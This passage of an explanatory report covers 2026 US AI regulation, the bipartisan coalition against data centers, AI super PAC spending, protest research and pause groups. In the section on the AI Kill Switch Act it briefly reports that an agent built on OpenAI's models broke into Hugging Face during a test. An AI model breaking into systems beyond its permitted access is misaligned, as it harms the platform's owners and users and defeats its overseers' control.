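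On July 23, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took up part of that draft. The act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of November.

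The industry objects to inconsistent state rules as well as strict ones. At a debate on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the aim was a harmonized national approach and warned that some services might leave states where compliance became too hard. Fiefia answered that even a three-year block was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would satisfy Fiefia's objection but leave companies with much the same mix of state rules.

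The fight over the FRONTIER Act matters less for the pace of AI than its intensity suggests. The bill would bar states from regulating in three areas, all of which concern information about AI systems. As introduced, it would leave generally applicable state law alone, which probably includes the zoning and permit rules that govern data centers. Even a complete industry victory on the bill would therefore leave the public's most direct means of slowing AI mostly intact.

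### Which AI rules would slow development

California's SB 1047 came closest to regulating the speed of development. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

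A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not let the state decide whether a company may train or release a model.

New York's RAISE Act lost a similar restriction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's approach, and the amended law relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Another California proposal, SB 813, began in 2025 as a plan for audits, in which the state would recognize private bodies that certify developers and certified companies would get some protection in lawsuits.

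| Measure | Outcome by December 2026 | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Speed, through conditions on training and release |
| California SB 53 | Signed in 2025 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 after the governor sought changes | Disclosure |
| Colorado AI Act | Passed in 2024, replaced in 2026 | Use of AI, mainly through notices |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate in 2026 | Disclosure |
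| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, under revision | Disclosure and audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, in committee | Operation of released systems, and possibly speed |

The measures that became law regulate what companies disclose or how AI is used. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.02 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Companies may still comply to avoid the bad publicity of a penalty, but publishing a safety plan diverts very little from research.

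This pattern has at least two explanations. Industry lobbying may have removed the costly clauses, as Wilson would predict. Or legislators may have wanted to learn more before restricting a technology they found hard to judge, in which case disclosure is a first step. Incident reports could supply the public evidence needed for a stricter bill. The industry also does not always get its way with the states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

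A state rule that restricted the speed of AI development might be hard to avoid. A developer can move a data center out of a state that bans construction, but it cannot easily escape a rule that covers any company offering its models to Californians unless it gives up the country's largest state market. SB 1047 would have applied in this way, so one governor's signature might have constrained frontier developers more than dozens of local construction bans. Developers therefore have strong reasons to fight such a bill, and they need to persuade only one governor.

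Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is one of two federal proposals that come closer to the development process. According to Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. That process could accelerate progress the most, but the bill would make it more visible without limiting it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face,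 a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing.

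## The left-right coalition against the AI industry in the United States

A federal limit on AI cannot pass without Republican votes, so the industry's opponents can win one only through a coalition of people from both parties, who may disagree about most other things.

The left-right coalition can block legislation more easily than it can pass it. Senators who dislike AI companies for different reasons can vote together to block a measure the companies want, as they did in July 2025 when they removed the proposed ban on state AI laws, but to pass a law they have to agree on its text. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan similarly distinguishes a coalition that demands accountability from one that is prepared to halt data center construction nationwide.

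### Who belongs and what they want

The proposal most likely to slow AI comes from the left. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop the construction and expansion of data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026), an opinion piece opposing it. Lacalle calls this an open-ended ban because Congress would first have to agree on everything from labor policy to the meaning of safe AI. Supporters might answer that an open-ended ban would give companies a reason to stop fighting legislation.

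Developers could avoid a national halt only by building abroad. Sanders also wants to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

A week after the November election, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal data center moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates will not rise, according to a Washington Examiner report on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, has said he would support local moratoriums.

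Some conservatives outside Congress worry more about AI itself than about data centers. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the ban on state AI laws. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it. Humans First, a right-wing populist group, campaigns for limits on AI too. In 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Trump to support AI tools that cure diseases but not autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control.

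Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council care most about pollution, water and the right to challenge projects. AI safety groups want rules for the most advanced models. Their best-funded ally is Public First, a super PAC network whose donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| Member | Main demand | Likely effect on the pace of frontier AI |
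|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | No new data centers until Congress passes a broad AI law | Large, if the halt lasted for years and developers could not build enough abroad |
| Hawley | No new data centers until Congress guarantees electricity rates | Small, because one law on rates could end the halt |
| Bannon and other signers of the 2025 statement | A ban on superintelligence | Large, if governments could enforce it |
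| Environmental groups | Strict reviews and less pollution | Delays at some sites and power plants |
| Public First | Stricter rules for AI developers | Small, if the rules only require tests and disclosure |

### Where the demands conflict

Hawley and Sanders both call for a "moratorium", but they mean different policies. If Congress guaranteed electricity rates, Hawley's reason for a moratorium would disappear, but most of what Sanders objects to would remain. Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wants a third version, a moratorium in his state that exempts projects that do not raise anyone's bills, pollute or involve secret deals.

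Protecting household bills can also work against environmental goals. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal have sponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source. Environmentalists are trying to stop the construction of on-site power sources because they are often highly polluting, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026).

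AI safety donors have their own reason to avoid a construction moratorium, because it could leave Anthropic, which rents its hardware, short of compute. NDTV Profit describes Public First and its main rival as "unabashed promoters of AI" that disagree about regulation. Public First can work with Sanders on testing rules but is unlikely to support the moratorium.

Federal power is another source of disagreement. A conservative may support a county's right to refuse a data center but oppose a federal ban. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) defends local communities' right to reject data centers and objects to a national ban as federal interference in land use.

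Even a narrow remedy with wide support can fail. The Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored in the Senate by the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, was meant to make technology companies pay for the power their data centers need. Trump said he would sign it. In September a Senate Democrat blocked the bill on the grounds that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), a partisan account sympathetic to the Democrats, reports critics' complaint that state utility commissions would have to consider new standards without having to adopt them. Democrats may have wanted a stronger bill, or may not have wanted to give Republicans a success seven weeks before an election.

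### The money in the 2026 campaign

Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First wants stricter rules. Estimates of the networks' spending differ because the estimates cover different races and periods.

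| Whose count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Its own spending | More than $63 million |
| Sledge, from federal records | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |

The first two figures add up to about $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's total. Leading the Future's support for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, accounts for just over $2 million of the gap because the tracker covers only Congress. Public First may also count costs that the tracker leaves out.

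Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of them (85 percent) had won and two races were undecided. One of the undecided races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future's candidate, Cindy Hyde-Smith, later lost. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59 percent) won. These win rates reflect which races the networks chose more than their influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help.

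Its most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give the industry an obvious ally.

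Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024, was a late exception. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million in the final weeks to help the Republican senator, Darline Graham. NDTV Profit puts the figure at more than $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and won.

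Even the winning candidates that Leading the Future backed may not vote as its donors would like. Donalds supported state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But the industry mostly needs to stop bills, and access to a few senators may be enough to do that.

### Whether AI moved votes

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. That would be evidence that AI hurt them only if boosters were clearly less common among the Republicans who won. The sample was also early and small, since Democrats had flipped 44 House seats by November 19.

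Better evidence comes from Republicans who turned against data centers and still lost. Husted lost his Senate seat to Sherrod Brown despite sponsoring the Ratepayer Protection Act. Mike Rogers backed a moratorium and lost the Senate race in Michigan. Texas governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more in August and stopped issuing them environmental permits in September, according to Lacalle. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to turn the pause into a formal moratorium. Voters may have doubted that these Republicans meant it, or preferred a Democrat who promised more, but the simplest explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans.

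The super PAC results support the same conclusion. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most Republicans backed by either super PAC network lost. Public First's money and its demand for stricter rules evidently did not protect Republicans from the swing against their party.

South Carolina is the best single case for an AI effect, but that effect is hard to separate from other factors. Andrews tied Graham's support for data centers to living costs and to her loyalty to Trump, and she also campaigned for phone-free schools. Democrats gained nine Senate seats that year, including in Alaska and Mississippi, and a gain that wide probably had causes well beyond one candidate's AI donors. Miller and colleagues also refer to "strong national headwinds" against Republicans.

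Many Republican voters opposed data centers and still voted Republican. Even if 15 percent of Republicans had deserted their party, a lot by recent standards, and all of them were among the 62 percent who opposed a local data center in the CBS News exit poll, 47 of every 62 Republican opponents, about three-quarters, would still have voted for their party. The coalition exists among voters, but the issue does not decide how most of its Republican members vote.

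Data centers may still have helped Democrats slightly by giving them a visible local example of rising costs and corporate influence. Brown and Hinojosa used the issue this way, as did several winning House candidates in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. A stronger test would compare these districts with similar ones where the Democrat said little about data centers.

Politicians will act on their own reading of the result, right or wrong. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was needed.

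### What the new majorities have promised and done

Most of the Democrats' promises stop well short of halting AI development. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, named protection from higher energy costs as a priority. Lori Trahan plans bills to require independent testing of leading models and make companies liable for harm their systems cause. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, went much further and called for a pause in the development of advanced AI to be among the party's first steps, according to a Guardian report cited in UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers*.

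Investigations will be easier than legislation, because a committee majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Hearings can produce evidence for later bills, though they do not restrict anyone's compute. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take power from their own committees.

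Members of Congress have also started on narrower bills about data centers. On November 11, Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced one to keep them off public land, where the administration has promoted building them partly as a way around state and local opposition. Members of both parties have proposed taxes. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego for a 10 percent tax on data center revenue. The Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno has proposed a tax equal to the value of any subsidy a data center receives from state or local government. The law firm warns its clients that the new Democrats are "not fully aligned" on the subject.

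Tax changes would affect every data center in the country, so companies could not avoid them by moving to another state. They would make computing more expensive without capping it, and Trump could veto them. Ed Mills, an analyst at Raymond James, suggested that Democrats could attach AI rules to routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. To block the rules, Trump would then have to veto a bill he needs.

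The first important law on data centers after the election makes them easier to build. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act shortens federal environmental reviews, limits who can sue over projects and reduces the courts' power to stop them. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

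The outgoing, Republican-led Congress passed the act, but Democrats could have stopped it. Fifteen senators from the Democratic caucus voted for it. If the bill's supporters also voted to end debate, three defections among the 15 would have left it short of the 60 votes it needed. The bill would also have failed in the House without the votes of 46 Democrats. Schumer supported it and the House Democratic leaders did not, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

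The act also meets much of the demand that left and right share. Federal energy regulators will set protections for other customers when a data center needs more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). New data centers must plan to pay for the extra power or build their own supply. Those rules address the complaint about bills, while the rest of the act speeds up construction. The same vote makes the moratorium look unlikely, because most of those 15 senators would have to reverse themselves before the moratorium bill could even reach Trump.

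### How Trump and the industry responded

Trump has offered voters relief on costs but no slowdown. After the election he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" from AI. According to Talking Points Memo, he also threatened to penalize US companies that build data centers overseas. Such penalties could make local opposition more effective, since building abroad is one way for developers to escape it. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett predicted that construction would continue, because most local measures do not affect existing projects.

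Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI and partly because they doubted the industry's spending would pay off. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said data centers would become harder to build.

Some technology groups quickly offered a compromise on costs. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026) describes a memo from a technology policy group, dated the day after the election. The memo proposes that data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of supplying their power, and that states require large industrial sites to disclose their water use. If adopted, these rules would give opponents who care mainly about bills less reason to support a moratorium.

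### What could split the coalition

Success may tie the issue too closely to Democrats for Republicans to join the opposition. On Newsweek's scale, Republicans in Congress already average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the parties are close on the other four AI topics it rates. When Senate Republicans promoted their bill on electricity costs, Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called it "fakery". The charge may be fair, but it gives Republicans little reason to try again. Trump's support for the industry adds to the pressure on them, and Hawley is so far the only Republican senator to back a federal moratorium.

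Labor unions divide the Democratic side. Many union members build data centers and power plants. Labor groups supported the permitting act, while most large environmental groups opposed it. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat known for his work on climate change, co-wrote the act and said it would create more than 100,000 "mostly union jobs". Ed Markey, another Democrat known for climate policy, called the act a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data center permits.

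The same division has stalled a bill in Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature. The POWER Act would make data centers report their water and energy use and give local communities more information about planned projects. It failed in the spring and again in the autumn session. Environmental advocates blamed proposals from organized labor and the data center industry. Open questions include whether data centers may run backup diesel generators around the clock and how far they must adjust their demand for power. The bill's sponsor, Robyn Gabel, answered "everything" when asked what remained to be settled, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

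Rivalry with China could turn conservatives against any national halt. Lacalle reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. He argues that the lead depends on how fast each country adds capacity, and that a 100-megawatt site takes less than a year to build in China and about two in the United States. But his figures also support the view that the United States could accept some delay, since it added about seven times as much compute as China. He says China's main constraint is access to advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. China may therefore be unable to catch up by building faster while the controls hold.

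Concern about China also unites the parties, and the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both support adding tighter limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Those limits would hurt Nvidia's sales and slow Chinese developers, while leaving more chips for American ones. A senator who wants the limits to keep the United States ahead has a reason to vote against Sanders's moratorium.

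## What research on protest movements says about stopping a technology

Opponents of AI who cannot get a law through Congress can still march, blockade offices or sue. Sociologists and political scientists have compared such campaigns since the 1970s to find out why some win and others fail. Their best evidence about stopping a technology comes from the movements against nuclear power.

### What counts as success

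William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) gave researchers two measures of a group's success, which were whether opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative and whether the people it spoke for gained the benefits it sought. Gamson applied them to a sample of 53 American groups that challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions and reform societies. Twenty groups won both and 22 won neither. Groups that wanted to get rid of their opponents, rather than win something from them, almost always failed. Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data in 1980 and argued that organization and tactics explained little and that groups tended to win during national crises such as wars.

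A campaign against a technology needs a third measure of success, which is whether it reduces the amount of the technology or delays its arrival. A group can win meetings with ministers, and even a new law, without doing either.

Felix Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a draft article on 18 industrialized democracies, tried to measure this third kind of success for nuclear power. For each country, Kolb calculated the share of intended reactors that the industry failed to build or had to shut down before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Nuclear power's share of a country's electricity would have been misleading, because it doesn't show how many reactors the industry had meant to build. That share was 37 percent in Switzerland and 12 percent in Canada, yet Kolb judged the Swiss movement far more successful. Official forecasts were a poor guide to the industry's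 intentions because they varied widely from year to year. Counts of blocked data centers likewise don't show how many data centers companies had meant to build.

### Why it is hard to show that protest was the cause

Even an accurate count of the reactors that were never built does not show that protesters stopped them. Public opinion, costs and protest tend to change together, and each affects the others. A lawsuit delays a reactor, the delay makes it more expensive, and the higher price makes it less popular and easier to cancel. If demand for electricity falls at the same time, the utility might have cancelled the reactor anyway. Kolb argues in *Protest and Opportunities* that this mix of causes is an important reason researchers struggle to explain what movements achieve.

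Researchers have three main models of how protest could change policy. In the direct model, a movement forces the change by its own strength. In the indirect model, it shifts public opinion or wins over politicians, and this then leads to the policy change. In the joint model, protest works only if the movement has public support or political allies at the same time.

The joint model, in which protest affects policy when it coincides with allies in power and favorable public opinion, has the most support. In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), Marco Giugni followed environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. He found little sign that protest changed policy on its own, and more sign of an effect when it had both. Edwin Amenta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1992 in a study of the Townsend movement, which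 campaigned in the 1930s for a monthly pension of $200 for older Americans. Its clubs had more influence on pensions where political conditions already favored spending.

### Divided politicians mattered more than large movements

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, which had similar goals but got different results. Kitschelt attributed the difference to each country's "political opportunity structure", meaning how easily new demands could enter the political system and how well the state could carry out its decisions.

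He classed Sweden as open to new demands and strong at carrying out policy, and France as closed and strong. The French movement had little influence on policy or on the building program. The United States was open and West Germany closed, but both were weak at carrying out policy, so opponents could obstruct reactors that the governments still officially wanted. Four countries are too few to test the explanation, because many other differences between them could account for the results.

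Kolb's larger comparison only partly supports Kitschelt. Across all 18 countries, the share of reactors stopped had no significant relationship with the openness of political institutions or with the strength of the movement, which Kolb scored from local resistance and mass protest. It was most strongly related to conflict over nuclear power among and within political parties, followed by hostile public opinion.

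Movements also did much better at keeping nuclear power out than at ending it. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had plans but no reactors when opposition began, and none of them built any. When Kolb removed these countries from his analysis, open institutions did become significant. He argues that governments defend a technology once they have spent heavily on it, so opponents can only obstruct individual projects, and for that they need courts and other points of access.

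These are simple correlations in a small sample, and the likely causes overlap. Politicians may have split over nuclear power because the movement was strong, in which case the weak result for movement strength would understate what protesters achieved. But the finding counts against the idea that a larger movement is enough by itself.

Kolb also explains why lawsuits may suit people who want to stop something. Judges usually struggle to bring about social change because they depend on governments to carry out their orders, but an anti-nuclear group needed only an order not to build. Kolb argues that public opinion matters only when voters care about an issue and the parties are divided over it. American politicians are divided over AI, but voters rank it low among their concerns.

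### Most projects meet little resistance

Researchers usually study cases where a protest movement formed, which leaves out the places where nobody objected. McAdam and Boudet (2012), in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place*, instead studied 20 US communities where companies had proposed environmentally risky energy projects between 2000 and 2005. They found very little opposition overall.

*Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) maps 649 cases of resistance to energy projects and reports that over a quarter of the projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed. This does not mean that a protest group has a one-in-four chance of winning, because the quarter includes projects that companies later finished. The map also covers only projects that faced organized opposition. Companies drop some uncontested projects too, so the figure doesn't show how many projects were stopped by protest.

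The choice of target can affect how much a protest campaign achieves. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by one animal rights group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and fur shops. The campaigns achieved different amounts of change, although the group used similar tactics in a similar political setting.

### Disruption and radical flanks

A "radical flank" is the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. It may make moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate US civil rights groups rose as radical groups became more prominent. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate faction more after reading about another faction's radical tactics.

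Violence has a worse record than nonviolent protest. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied mass nonviolent campaigns that had armed groups alongside them. The campaigns often succeeded despite the armed groups, which were seldom the reason for their success.

Most academics who study protest think that nonviolent disruption can help. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69 percent of 120 experts called disruptive tactics effective for issues that already have high public awareness and support. The survey collected professional opinions and did not test the tactics. It also did not cover issues where the public shares the protesters' worry but does not agree with their demand. Protests can also win donations and sympathy without delaying a technology.

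### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists often cite a rule that a movement wins once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth's work with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth noticed that none had failed when at least 3.5 percent of the population actively participated at the campaign's peak. Chenoweth later found two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and warned against treating the figure as a law. Many campaigns won with far fewer people.

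The data covers only campaigns to topple a government, expel an occupier or win territory. These can work because a government cannot rule if soldiers refuse orders and officials stay at home. An AI developer depends on chips, electricity, engineers, investors and customers, and a march takes none of these away. Campaigns that draw 3.5 percent of the population are also rare and usually have wide support already, so their size may be more a sign of coming victory than its cause.

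In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. Much smaller crowds can dominate the news without changing policy. In February 2003, at least 750,000 people marched in London against invading Iraq, but British forces joined the invasion the next month.

### Groups that want to halt AI

Four conditions recur in successful campaigns: a specific target, a decision that is not yet final, allies in government, and a cheap substitute for what the campaign wants to stop. The evidence is weakest for substitutes. Aerosol sprays fit the pattern, since manufacturers had cheap alternatives when the United States banned most uses of ozone-damaging propellants in 1978. But Kolb found no significant link between a country's dependence on imported energy and the success of its anti-nuclear movement, though import dependence is a crude measure of how costly the alternatives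 were.

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a global pause on the development of more powerful AI, supervised by an international agency. It is now a federation of groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people attended the British branch's first protest. About 300 joined a march in London in February 2026, which the branch calls the largest protest solely about the risks of AI. The branch's yearly budget is around £100,000 (*One year of PauseAI UK*).

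The branch says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. A sympathetic commenter disputed this, noting that half the marchers in February came with Pull the Plug, a newer group focused on AI's present harms. By his count, about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people called for a pause at four protests since 2023. Hundreds marched again in November (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*), but that figure is too vague to settle the dispute. Even if attendance kept doubling at the claimed rate from 300, a march of a million people would be almost seven years away.

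PauseAI gains more volunteers from alarming news than from its own work. Formosa Deportiva reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, PauseAI gained about 100 volunteers a week. It gained 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI UK expects this pattern and sees its job as turning concern into organized pressure. In one of its scenarios, a million people march on Westminster after a serious AI accident, and the prime minister then opens talks on a pause. One commenter guessed the probability of each step and put the chance of the whole sequence at roughly 0.5 percent.

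PauseAI UK's results so far are mostly what Gamson called acceptance. It organized an open letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, held a conference in the European Parliament and helped bring about a parliamentary debate. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 3 Pro model before release, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter or the press coverage may have helped, or Google may have already planned to do this. Either way, early access for testers changes how a company checks a model. PauseAI UK's short-term priority is a law on developers' liability for harm, which it considers the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon.

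Stop AI, a smaller group based near San Francisco, demands a permanent worldwide ban and has blockaded AI companies' offices. In February 2025 police arrested one of its organizers, Wynd Kaufmyn, at OpenAI's entrance. In 2026 a jury convicted her of misdemeanors including trespassing, rejecting her argument that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm (NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she was due to serve seven. About 20 supporters attended a press conference, and the group has started to lobby San Francisco's city government instead of the companies, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The blockades have brought news coverage, but no one has shown that they caused any delay.

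The campaigners disagree about disruption. Pull the Plug, with about 300 members, interrupts industry events. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organization, told Formosa Deportiva that such direct action was "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray the movement as criminal. Research on radical flanks gives some support to concerns about violence, such as the petrol bomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, but less to concerns about nonviolent disruption, such as interrupting a dinner.

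A broader alliance may matter more than either group. Irreplaceable, which climate activists and civil rights and union leaders founded in August, held a walkout in 50 US cities and campuses on October 20 to demand a freeze on AI development. Its partners include National Nurses United and Public Citizen, so it can call on their members, who joined for other reasons (Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). Turnout was small in San Francisco, the industry's home city, where about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

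### Why a building is an easier target than a field of research

Local campaigns against data centers meet more of the four conditions than campaigns to halt AI do.

| Condition | Against one data center | Against frontier AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target | One site and one developer | Several companies in several countries |
| Decision not yet final | Often a permit or rezoning vote | No single vote, and companies keep starting new training runs |
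| Allies in government | Local officials who need few votes to keep their seats | Some legislators, but not the US president |
| Cheap substitute | Often another site | None for companies competing to build the most capable system |

People near a site also have something immediate to lose. Formosa Deportiva reports that developers plan at least 21 data centers in Scotland, and that the supporter list of the conservation charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland has grown from 400 to 4,000.

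A developer that can build elsewhere has less reason to spend years fighting in court than one with no other site. This makes it easier for local opponents to win, but the project will probably move to another site.

Political allies are the condition that has changed most. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what protests against genetically modified crops imply for pausing AI, concluded that the lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for optimism. By late 2026, some AI companies were asking for federal and international rules, and politicians were divided over AI, as they had been over nuclear power in the countries where anti-nuclear movements did best. But politicians mostly disagree about how to regulate AI, which gives protesters less of an opening than a dispute over whether to build it would.

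Kolb's finding about prevention can support either side. AI is already in daily use, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, which puts it closer to nuclear power in France than in Norway. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a ban on it would be prevention. But the companies that would build it use the same chips, staff and data centers for their current products, and they would defend that investment.

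The movement to pause AI lacks a specific target, and PauseAI UK proposes the supply of advanced chips, which it considers concentrated enough for governments to enforce a pause. This would give the movement a physical target, but the few governments that control the supply would make the decisions, and city councils and zoning boards would have no say.

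## Local opposition to data centers

City councils and zoning boards help decide where companies can build data centers. A large data center needs approvals from several public bodies, and opponents can try to block or delay each approval.

### How residents can stop or delay a project

Most fights begin with zoning, the local rules on what owners may build on each piece of land. If the rules already allow a data center, the developer can build "by right", and officials can check only whether the plans meet published standards. Otherwise, the developer has to ask the council to rezone the land, and the council can refuse. In Prosper, Texas, a developer needed a zoning change for a $580 million data center. The planning commission voted 7–0 to recommend denial, and the developer withdrew the request in September 2026, hours before the town council was due to discuss it, according to CBS News'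 *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

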